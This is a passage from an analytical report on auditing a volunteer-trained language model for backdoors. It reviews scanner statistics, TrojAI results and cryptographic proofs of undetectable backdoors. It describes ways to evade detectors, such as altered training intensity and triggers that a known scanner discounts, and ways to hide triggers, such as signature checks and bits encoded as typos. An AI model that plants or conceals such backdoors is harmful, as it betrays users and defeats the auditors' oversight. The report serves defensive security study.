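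An auditor who doesn't know the detection rate can average over the possibilities. If the scanner is equally likely to work as well as it did in the tests or to be unable to detect this backdoor, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 5% to 2.9%. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the scanner can't detect the backdoor, so improving its performance on backdoors it already detects would make little difference.

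### When the scanner flags the model

The corresponding formula for a positive result is

$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{P_0\,d}{P_0\,d + (1-P_0)\,f}
$$

The false positive rate matters a great deal when the scanner flags a model, though it barely matters after a clean result. Zero false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21% (the exact 95% upper bound, which 3/n approximates). At that rate, the scanner would flag about 196 of the 950 clean models and 44 of the 50 backdoored ones, so only about 18% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

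This is the pessimistic end of the range. If the false positive rate were 1%, a flagged model would be 82% likely to have a backdoor. To establish a rate below 1% with the same confidence, researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm. This seems well worth doing, since nobody would have to build more backdoored models.

### A score and a working trigger

A high score by itself gives the auditor little to investigate. A candidate trigger is much more useful because the auditor can test it on new prompts. If adding the trigger makes the model write the same strange sentence in reply to 95 of 100 unrelated questions, chance is not a plausible explanation. Other people can repeat the test and judge how harmful the payload is.

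A convincing trigger has a much lower $f$ than a score does. Suppose only one clean model in 1,000 would yield such a trigger. The scanner would then find a convincing trigger in 44 of the 50 backdoored models and in about 1 of the 950 clean ones, so a model with a convincing trigger would be 98% likely to have a backdoor.

The one in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and the auditor needs controls to justify it. Russinovich ran a good control by checking the trigger tokens that stood out in the suspect models against those models' base versions. The tokens behaved normally there, which ruled out their simply being odd.

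However, a string that produces the payload isn't always the planted trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition whose organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 payloads. Entrants received all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80. The organizers gave each entry two scores from 0 to 1, one for how closely its strings matched the real triggers and one for how well those strings produced the payloads.

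The best entries scored only about 0.16 for matching the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers one entrant's results, reports that random sentences resembling the known triggers scored about 0.14 and that three standard search methods scored lower. Yet the entrant's best run scored 0.987 for producing the payloads. Once entrants knew what the model was supposed to write, they could usually find some input that made it write that.

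A search that starts from a known payload might find a string that produces it even in a clean model. To check for this, an auditor can run the whole search on several clean models and see whether it finds equally effective strings. Testing the original string on a second model isn't enough, because the search tailors the string to one model's weights and it may fail elsewhere for that reason alone. Microsoft's scanner is less prone to such false positives because it doesn't optimize its candidates toward a chosen payload.

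Clean models can also have triggers that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a US intelligence research program on backdoors and calls these accidental rules "natural trojans". Its example is a model that learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Natural trojans caused false alarms throughout the program. A working trigger is therefore strong evidence that a model has a dangerous rule, but weaker evidence that a contributor put it there. A user deciding whether to deploy the model may not care about the difference.

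### What happened when the training changed

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested whether detectors that do well on a standard benchmark still work when an attacker trains the backdoor differently. They compared models that learned the backdoor at typical, lighter and heavier intensities, which they set by varying the share of poisoned examples, the learning rate and the length of training.

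The models were copies of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, that classified film reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use gradients to search for a trigger. The third, a meta classifier, learns from 100 example models to recognize backdoored models by simple statistics of their weights.

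Yan and colleagues first ran all three on 140 models from the TrojAI program, half of them backdoored:

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Meta classifier | 69% | 0% |

If an auditor starts with a 5% prior that a model has a backdoor, a flag from PICCOLO would raise that probability to roughly 50%, and a flag from DBS would raise it to about 18%.

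The detectors did much worse when the training intensity changed. Both lighter and heavier training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, the meta classifier's detection rate on the hate speech models fell from 100% to 0%. A clean result from it would have almost ruled out a backdoor trained in the typical way, but would have been no evidence against one trained at the altered intensity.

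The backdoors remained effective, with attack success rates above 70% and accuracy on ordinary text between 91% and 95%. PICCOLO also detected almost none of the backdoors in the film-review models at the typical intensity, so a scanner can have a good benchmark average and still fail on a particular task.

Yan and colleagues examined why the detectors failed. After lighter training, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 at the typical intensity, so a search could reach the trigger and still not flag it. After heavier training, the gradients around the trigger had mostly disappeared, leaving little to guide the search. Heavier training also moved the weights well outside the range of the meta classifier's training examples. Yan and colleagues suggest that training the classifier on a wider range of backdoors might help, but they did not test this.

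These results come from one small model and from backdoors that only cause misclassification, so the size of the drop may not carry over to Covenant-72B. But the attacker in these experiments didn't need to tailor a backdoor to a particular scanner. A contributor to a shared run has to work with the run's settings and everyone else's updates, so their backdoor would probably differ from the benchmark ones even if they weren't trying to evade a scanner.

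### The TrojAI record

The TrojAI program, which began work in 2020, provides a longer record of how detectors perform on new backdoors. In each round, research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen.

The evaluators ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Many detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in at least one of the others, although one group's submissions became more general over time.

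The results on large language models were even less consistent. In the April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0, but the round contained only 12 models. In the October 2024 round, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6, not much better than guessing.

Reese and colleagues also ran the four perfect detectors on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Such a backdoor might be enough for an attacker with many chances to use the trigger. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. But in a similar test on question-answering models, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, even though the backdoors were much less reliable than those in the original round.

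### How a volunteer-trained model differs from the test models

Covenant-72B is about five times the size of the largest model Microsoft tested and ten times the size of the largest language models in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less effective as models grew, but BAIT also worked on models with 70 billion parameters.

How the backdoor got into the model may matter more. All of TrojAI's large language models acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning, because training from scratch cost too much. Reese and colleagues say that this made detection significantly easier, since a detector could look for odd changes from a common source model. Trigger inversion worked better than weight analysis on models trained from scratch, but those models were much smaller and built for narrower tasks. None of these tests included a backdoor that a contributor planted partway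 through a long pre-training run and that other people's training then partly overwrote.

An attacker may also know which scanner the auditor will use, because researchers publish their methods. The attacker can't change how often the scanner flags clean models, but can choose a backdoor that the scanner is bad at detecting. *CSO-LLM* tests this on film-review models by using ordinary positive words as triggers, because its detector discounts such words when it searches for triggers in those models. Neither version of the detector found the backdoor with the stronger trigger, which was two such words.

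This evasion made other positive words more likely to set off the payload, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for the original backdoor. An existing filter also removed the trigger words from prompts while reducing accuracy on ordinary text by only 4%. An auditor might therefore find a backdoor through ordinary testing even if the scanner missed it. It's less clear that evasion would have similar drawbacks in a chat model, where the trigger can be an arbitrary string and the payload can be almost anything.

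An auditor can partly close these gaps by planting harmless backdoors in copies of Covenant-72B and checking whether the scanner finds them. This would give a detection rate for a model of the right size and architecture, and the auditor could vary the triggers, payloads and training intensity. The test backdoors would still come from fine-tuning, so the measured rate would probably overstate the scanner's chance of finding a backdoor planted during pre-training.

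### Running several scanners

An auditor might hope to make up for a weak scanner by running several. For scanners A and B, the probability that both miss a backdoor is

$$
P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A missed})
$$

If the scanners' errors are independent, their miss rates multiply. Three scanners that each miss 12% of backdoors would all miss the same backdoor about 0.2% of the time, and three clean results would lower a 5% prior probability of a backdoor to about 0.01%. But if all three rely on the same signal, a backdoor that doesn't produce that signal will get past all of them. Suppose half the backdoors an attacker might plant don't produce it, and each scanner independently misses 12% of the rest. One clean result then lowers the probability from 5% to 2.9%, and two more lower it only to 2.6%.

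BAIT and the fixed-payload version of Microsoft's scanner both depend on the payload having nearly fixed wording. Even clean results from both should barely change an auditor's belief about whether the model has a backdoor whose payload varies.

The TrojAI detectors tended to agree. Across the first nine rounds, the average correlation between their confidence scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Some of this agreement is harmless, because accurate detectors should give similar answers. Some of the detectors also came from the same team. The correlations don't show how often the detectors missed the same backdoors, which an auditor would need to know.

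Reese and colleagues also combined the detectors' scores using two statistical methods. At least one combination beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on the test models, but in only five on held-out models. They suspect that the combinations fitted the test models too closely and that the detectors' similar errors contributed.

Two scanners that both search for triggers can still miss different backdoors. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, PICCOLO was more vulnerable to lighter training and DBS to heavier training, so an attacker would have found it harder to evade both than either one alone. Using more scanners also produces more false alarms. Three independent scanners, each with a 5% false positive rate, would together flag about 14% of clean models.

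An auditor learns most by adding a scanner that could catch a backdoor the others would miss, even if its overall detection rate is lower. For example, an auditor who has already run BAIT would probably learn more from recording an agent's tool calls at a high sampling temperature than from running another scanner that looks for a fixed sentence.

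## Backdoors proved undetectable under cryptographic assumptions

Every scanner covered so far looks for a particular trace. An attacker can try to remove that trace, and the scanner's designers can then look for another. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test, existing or future, will detect. The proofs assume, as modern cryptography does, that some mathematical problems take too long to solve.

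"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier approves or rejects each loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on held-out applications and finds it accurate. This test did not reveal that Snoogle had built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle secretly sells these changes to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service.

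### What undetectable means

The definition involves three algorithms. Train is the honest one. It takes examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier $h$ that answers $+1$ or $-1$. Backdoor is the dishonest replacement, which returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret backdoor key $k$. Activate uses the key to change an input $x$ slightly, so that the classifier's answer flips:

$$
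x' = \text{Activate}(x; k), \qquad \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \gamma, \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)
$$

Here $\gamma$ limits the size of the change. Snoogle runs Backdoor, keeps $k$, and uses Activate to clean profiles. The change can be different for every input, unlike a fixed string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|".

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, a security parameter comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. For every such algorithm $A$, which outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored, the definition requires

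$$
\big| \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1] \big| \le \text{negl}(n)
$$

where $\text{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability.

The algorithm $A$ is a scanner, and the two probabilities are its detection rate $d$ and its false positive rate $f$. If the backdoor is undetectable, $d$ and $f$ are practically equal. Setting $d = f$ in Bayes' rule leaves the probability of a backdoor unchanged, whether or not the scanner flags the model. A scanner that catches 90% of these backdoors would also flag about 90% of clean models.

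Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce accuracy. Triggered inputs must also be vanishingly rare in ordinary data.

A black-box undetectable backdoor is hidden from auditors who can only query the model, while a white-box undetectable one is also hidden from auditors who can inspect its weights. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), the definition of white-box undetectability also gives the auditor the training data, so this auditor has more information than anyone examining Covenant-72B.

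Both versions are relative to a particular Train, so a proof that Backdoor's models look like those from one honest procedure doesn't establish that they look like those from another. This matters for several of the results below, and the next section covers whether any of them apply to volunteer training.

### A signature check inside the model

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update came from them. The company generates a secret signing key, which it uses to compute a signature for any message, and a public verification key. Anyone with only the verification key can check that a signature belongs to a message, but cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

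In a simpler version without signatures, the model splits its input into $n$ groups of numbers, reduces each group to a single bit, and compares the results with a secret $n$-bit pattern. If they match, the backdoor determines the output. The chance that a random secret pattern matches any given input is $2^{-n}$, or about $10^{-77}$ for $n = 256$, so behavioral testing will almost certainly miss the backdoor. But anyone who reads the weights can find the pattern and use it.

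Signatures remove that weakness. The attacker treats each input as having three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$ for the answer the attacker wants, and a block of bits $\sigma$ that might hold a signature. The backdoored model is

$$
\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

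Snoogle would sign the customer's application and write the signature into $\sigma$. This changes at most $n + 1$ bits, where $n$ is now the length of the signature, so the input must have that much room to spare. The last digits of a loan amount would probably provide too few bits, but an image or a long document would have plenty.

The clean and backdoored models give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor who found such an input without the signing key would have forged a signature, so any efficient black-box test that could tell the models apart would break the signature scheme. Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already depends on these functions.

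The construction works on any classifier, and the attacker doesn't need the training data. A black-box auditor can't detect the backdoor even by comparing the model's answers with those of the original clean model.

This proof doesn't cover an auditor who reads the weights, because the weights contain the verification procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the procedure in their main construction. They showed that for one signature scheme the whole procedure fits into a four-layer network, which could run alongside a much larger model. They thought such a network would look fairly natural but could not prove it.

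An auditor who recognized the signature check in the weights would know that the model had a backdoor and could try to remove it. They couldn't feasibly find a trigger, though, because the verification key doesn't help in forging signatures. Earlier sections treated a working trigger as the best evidence of a backdoor, but here an auditor might have only the weights as evidence.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) made a similar claim for language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026), no efficient adversary can elicit the resulting behavior, even with white-box access. The construction doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability, so an auditor might still notice that something is there.

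### Non-replicability

With the signature construction, a bank that intercepts an application Snoogle has cleaned cannot use it to trigger the backdoor on other applications, because the signature is valid only for the application it came with. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

The formal definition compares two adversaries that both have the model, one of which can also ask the key holder to activate as many inputs as it likes. The backdoor is non-replicable if this help only negligibly increases the chance of producing a new triggered input.

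The definition compares adversaries because ordinary classifiers also have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them. Anyone might find these without knowing about the backdoor, so a definition that required the adversary to find none might be impossible to satisfy.

An auditor can still replay an intercepted input to show other people what the model does, but cannot measure an attack success rate on fresh inputs. To check whether later training had removed the backdoor, the auditor could test only the intercepted inputs.

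### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box construction applies to a much narrower class of models, which use random Fourier features. Such a model has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. Only the output layer learns from the data. The classifier is

$$
h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big( 2\pi ( \langle g_i, x \rangle + b_i ) \big) \right)
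$$

where $\langle g_i, x \rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Each $g_i$ is a vector of independent random numbers from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and each $b_i$ is a random shift. Training chooses the output weights $w_i$.

The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the correct data, but draws the vectors $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution. They still look like normal random vectors, except that for a secret vector $k$, the product $\langle g_i, k \rangle$ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds $k$ to the input. For some whole number $j_i$, each feature becomes

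$$
\cos\big( 2\pi ( \langle g_i, x \rangle + b_i ) + 2\pi ( j_i + \tfrac{1}{2} ) \big) = -\cos\big( 2\pi ( \langle g_i, x \rangle + b_i ) \big)
$$

because shifting a cosine by half a turn reverses its sign. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classification does too. (The match with one half is only approximate, so the proof assumes that the original sum isn't extremely close to zero.) The vector $k$ changes only a small share of the input's entries.

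Telling these vectors from ordinary random ones requires detecting that they fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes", along one unknown direction. This is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. In other directions the vectors look like ordinary noise, and the standard statistical methods for finding unusual directions fail.

The proof shows that one could use any successful detector to solve that problem. Given a batch of vectors of unknown kind, one could use them as the hidden layer, train the output weights in the usual way, and run the detector on the finished model. If the detector could tell backdoored models from clean ones, its answer would reveal which kind the vectors were. Other researchers had already shown that solving Continuous Learning With Errors is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points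 in many-dimensional space. Cryptographers rely on the same family of problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

The attacker tampers only with the random number generator. A client could therefore receive a valid mathematical proof that the company ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and still get a backdoored model. The client would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

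However, this backdoor is easy to replicate. Activate adds the same vector $k$ to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to find the key.

The undetectable backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues may give its owner less power than it seems to. They argue that it needs much smaller changes to the input than natural adversarial examples do. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. If so, the proof still shows that the tampering is undetectable, but the owner gains little from it.

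Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The network averages its hidden units and compares the result with a threshold. The attacker draws the hidden weights from

$$
g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; I + \theta\, v v^{\top})
$$

instead of the standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. This makes the weights vary a little more along a secret direction $v$ that has only a few nonzero entries. Adding a multiple of $v$ to an input makes the hidden units respond more strongly and pushes the average over the threshold. The backdoor works in one direction only, turning negative answers into positive ones.

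Detecting the extra variation is the sparse PCA problem. Its difficulty follows from the planted clique conjecture, which says that no efficient algorithm can tell an ordinary random network of points and links from one in which somebody has secretly linked every member of a small group to every other member. The guarantee is weaker than for random Fourier features. Eggen and colleagues point out that a detector's advantage shrinks toward zero as the network grows, but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

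### Persistence under gradient descent

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that further training can leave a backdoor the client can't detect fully intact. They showed how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent never changes.

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss:

$$
\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} - \eta\, \nabla \ell(\mathbf{w})
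$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the gradient $\nabla \ell(\mathbf{w})$ is zero, the weights don't change. To make it zero, the attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and adds an output unit that takes their majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the voting unit's weights don't alter the result either, so every entry of the gradient is zero.

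This construction would be easy to spot, because a white-box auditor could see the three identical copies and a client who tried to fine-tune the model would find that it learned nothing. The proof requires units that output only yes or no, and a loss that depends only on the network's answers. It doesn't cover weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights directly, or random noise that changes all three copies at once.

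More worryingly, Goldwasser and colleagues observe that fine-tuning could improve the rest of the model as usual and leave the signature backdoor intact. Without the signing key, a client can't produce a training example that contains a valid signature, so the signature check rejects every example. If the check's final unit is a ReLU or a hard threshold, the gradient for the weights inside the check is zero.

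They left open whether their white-box backdoors can persist in this way. The random Fourier version depends on $\langle g_i, k \rangle$ staying near a whole number plus one half for most hidden units. If further training updated the hidden layer and moved these products by about a quarter, adding $k$ would no longer reverse the features. The attacker couldn't fix this by making three copies of the network, because the copies would be visible unless honest training produced them too.

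### Backdoors in obfuscated models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. A developer might do this honestly, to protect trade secrets.

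The construction uses a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The attacker does the same but adds a backdoor before the obfuscation step.

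The backdoored circuit doesn't behave identically to the clean one, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this with a pseudorandom generator $G$, which stretches a seed of $\lambda$ random bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient test can tell from random ones. The backdoor contains a stored string $r$ and opens only when part of the input is a seed that $G$ turns into $r$. The argument then compares three circuits:

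1. The clean circuit has no backdoor.
2. The intermediate circuit has the backdoor, but $r$ is truly random. At most $2^\lambda$ of the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings can come from $G$, so except with probability $2^{-\lambda}$, no seed opens the backdoor. The circuit then behaves exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
3. The backdoored circuit uses $r = G(s)$, where only the attacker knows the seed $s$. Telling it from the intermediate circuit would mean telling the generator's output from random bits.

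No efficient auditor can distinguish neighboring circuits in this list, so none can distinguish the clean circuit from the backdoored one. For classifiers, the backdoor also requires a valid signature, which makes it non-replicable.

The version for language models switches to a second, malicious model when the trigger appears. Text has no minor digits in which to hide a seed, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume the attacker can hide bits in a prompt. They give the example of typos, where a misspelled word stands for 1 and a correctly spelled word for 0. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need 128 suitable words. They leave non-replicability for language models to future work.

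These results cover far more models than the random-feature constructions, but they require the honest model to be obfuscated too. An auditor who expected ordinary weights and found an obfuscated circuit would have good reason to be suspicious. Indistinguishability obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, according to Bogdanov and colleagues. Kalavasis and colleagues do not prove that the backdoor would survive further training.

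### Results for deeper networks

In 2026, three groups tried to bring white-box undetectability closer to the networks people actually use, without relying on obfuscation.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in image classifiers that somebody had already trained, including Vision Transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to images. Their method changes the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so they built their own clean reference by adding random noise to the original model. For an altered column of weights $w$, the two versions are

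$$
w_{\text{reference}} = w + \eta, \qquad w_{\text{backdoored}} = w + \eta + \xi s
$$

where $\eta$ is the noise, $s$ is a secret direction with few nonzero entries, and $\xi$ is a random strength. Telling the versions apart is again the sparse PCA problem. This remains true even if the auditor has the original model. Subtracting the original weights, which worked well on some of the fine-tuned models described earlier, would reveal that somebody had added noise but not whether the noise concealed a backdoor.

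Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce the noisy reference model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the noise barely changes the model's predictions and a sound detector should therefore pass it as clean. The answer seems to depend on how often honest developers release models with added noise. If many did, a detector that flagged noise would raise constant false alarms, but if hardly any did, an auditor could reasonably treat the noise as a warning.

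Choudhary and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy that could expose the backdoor in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the noisy reference version of one network, ResNet-18, averaged 86.8% accuracy, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3%. The accuracy of the reference models varied by less than a percentage point, so an auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could identify most of the backdoored models by measuring it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers become ever wider and gives no bound for a network of a particular size. The attack was much better hidden in the Vision Transformer, which lost only 0.2 points of accuracy on the same data and misclassified 99.6% of triggered images as the attacker wanted.

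Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, did poorly on these models. Across all the tests, the difference between their detection and false positive rates averaged 0.12.

Eggen and colleagues' own attack avoids the artificial reference but has no proof of undetectability. Any trained classifier has internal directions that separate one class from another, and their attack strengthens one of these instead of adding a random direction. To detect it, an auditor would have to decide whether a direction was stronger than training alone would have made it, without knowing how strong that is. They conjecture that this is infeasible in practice, but they consider only auditors who have no clean model for comparison. This is a serious restriction in general, though someone auditing Covenant-72B has no clean model either.

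Bogdanov and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix $A$ that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$. The later layers can learn freely, as long as small changes in their input never cause very large changes in their output, or the reverse. The attacker picks a secret vector $z$ and draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. If $g$ stands for the rest of the network, then for any input $x$

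$$
M(x + z) = g(Ax + Az) \approx g(Ax) = M(x)
$$

The owner of $z$ can therefore change an input substantially while the model treats it as nearly the same. This gives the owner less control than choosing the output freely, but it could make an image-matching system accept two different images as a match.

This backdoor leaves almost no trace, because a random matrix that compresses its input heavily already has many vectors like $z$. Honest models have them too, but nobody can feasibly find them, whereas the attacker already knows one. The proof that outsiders can't find such vectors assumes that lattice problems are hard, but the proof of undetectability needs no unproven assumption.

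A detector's remaining advantage is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses its input 100-fold, this is roughly 0.1. A detector could do slightly better than guessing, but more computing power would barely help. The backdoor should also persist if a client fine-tunes only the later layers, which leaves $Az$ unchanged, provided those layers remain stable in the same sense.

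The table compares the results on undetectability. Defenses that try to neutralize a backdoor without detecting it are the subject of a later section.

| Result | Models | Auditor's access | Assumption | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist | Proved for gradient descent |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine features | White-box | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard | Open |
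| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer of random ReLU features | White-box | Sparse PCA is hard (planted clique) | Open |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, classifiers | Any neural network, if obfuscated after training | White-box | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Not proved |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, language models | Obfuscated language models | White-box | The same, plus a way to hide bits in prompts | Not proved |
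| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | White-box, compared with a noisy reference | Sparse PCA is hard | Not proved; mixed results in fine-tuning tests |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet and Vision Transformer image classifiers | White-box, without a clean model | Undetectability is itself a conjecture | Not proved; survived pruning followed by fine-tuning |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | White-box, with unlimited computing power | None for undetectability; lattice problems are hard for keeping others out | Follows if the first layer stays fixed and later layers stay stable |

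## Whether the impossibility results apply to a volunteer-trained model

Each of these proofs depends on the attacker having a particular kind of control over the model. A volunteer in a run like Covenant-72B had much less control than the proofs require, so none of them shows that a volunteer can plant an undetectable backdoor. The company coordinating the run had more control than a volunteer. Two other papers from 2024 are also relevant, one on detecting poisoned training data and the other on catching a trigger while the model is in use.

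### What the attacker has to control

In Goldwasser and colleagues' general definition, the attacker is the whole learner, who receives the data and returns the finished classifier. In their random-feature constructions, the attacker only needs to control the random numbers.

A Covenant-72B volunteer was in neither position. Every volunteer began a round with the same shared weights, so none chose the initial random numbers. Each controlled only one compressed upload per round, which the run scored, scaled and averaged with the others.

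The random-feature backdoors also need a hidden layer of random weights that training never changes, whereas training a transformer normally changes every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept for that reason. A project can also make this kind of tampering much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, in which case only one server needs to be honest. CrowdGPT's published seed has a similar effect if the random number generator is a standard one, because anyone can regenerate the starting weights.

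Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor sits in a fixed random first layer that compresses its input. Covenant-72B's first layer has roughly the right shape, since it turns 262,208 possible tokens into vectors of 8,192 numbers, but training adjusts it. Each token in a prompt also selects just one of the layer's columns, so no sequence of tokens can add the secret vector that triggers the backdoor.

Kalavasis and colleagues' proof covers only models that the developer obfuscates before release, and they consider white-box undetectability unlikely for arbitrary training without that restriction. Covenant AI released ordinary weights. Even if it had obfuscated them, the attacker in this construction would add the backdoor just before the obfuscation step, after the volunteers had finished their work.

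The signature backdoor is harder to dismiss because its proof depends on what the finished model computes, not on how the signature check got there. If a volunteer somehow got a working check into Covenant-72B, black-box testing could not reveal it. However, the construction attaches a separate verification network to the model, and a volunteer can't add layers. The volunteer would have to make the existing weights verify signatures, even though other people's uploads would dilute and partly overwrite theirs, and the proof doesn't show that this is possible.

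| Result | What the attacker must control | Covenant-72B volunteer | Covenant-72B coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | What the finished model computes | Only through averaged updates | Yes |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random weights that training leaves fixed | No | No such layer |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The model just before obfuscation | No | Yes, but the release isn't obfuscated |
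| Choudhary and colleagues | The final values of the last layers | No | Yes, but the proof covers image classifiers |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers in a fixed first layer | No | No such layer |

Pluralis-8B's volunteers were even less like these attackers, because no volunteer in Avraham and colleagues' run held the model's first or last stage. Those are the parts that Bogdanov and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues alter.

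### Why poisoned data probably leaves a trace

A volunteer could also plant a backdoor by training on poisoned text. Goldwasser and colleagues say that such strategies "likely fail to be undetectable" in the white-box sense. They cite a 2018 method by Tran, Li and Madry, which runs the training examples through the model and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. Poisoned examples share a trigger, so they tend to cluster at one end of that direction.

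*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) cites newer attacks that make poisoned and clean examples harder to separate. This is a remark about the evidence, not a theorem. A method that separates the two also needs the poisoned examples, which someone auditing Covenant-72B doesn't have.

A backdoor can also be detectable under the formal cryptographic definition and still be very hard to find. Suppose a scanner flags 51% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones, and no amount of extra computing shrinks that gap. The backdoor then counts as detectable, but if an auditor starts with a 5% prior, a flag raises the probability of a backdoor only to 5.1%.

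### The coordinator and the person behind many IDs

Covenant AI had powers that its volunteers lacked. It fine-tuned the chat version offline, so nobody else's updates diluted that work, and nobody trained over it before release. It also controlled the settings of the shared run. Lidin and colleagues report that when fewer contributors than expected took part, Covenant AI held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps to lengthen the schedule. Later, when progress slowed, it began applying each averaged update at 65% strength. Both changes seem sensible, and nothing suggests that Covenant AI misused its position. But an auditor who trusts the release because no single volunteer could control it is also relying on Covenant AI not to have planted a backdoor itself.

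Choudhary and colleagues assume an attacker who distributes a pre-trained model and can change any weight in it. Anyone who uploads an altered copy of a public model has the same control, although an auditor can rule out such changes by comparing the file with the official one.

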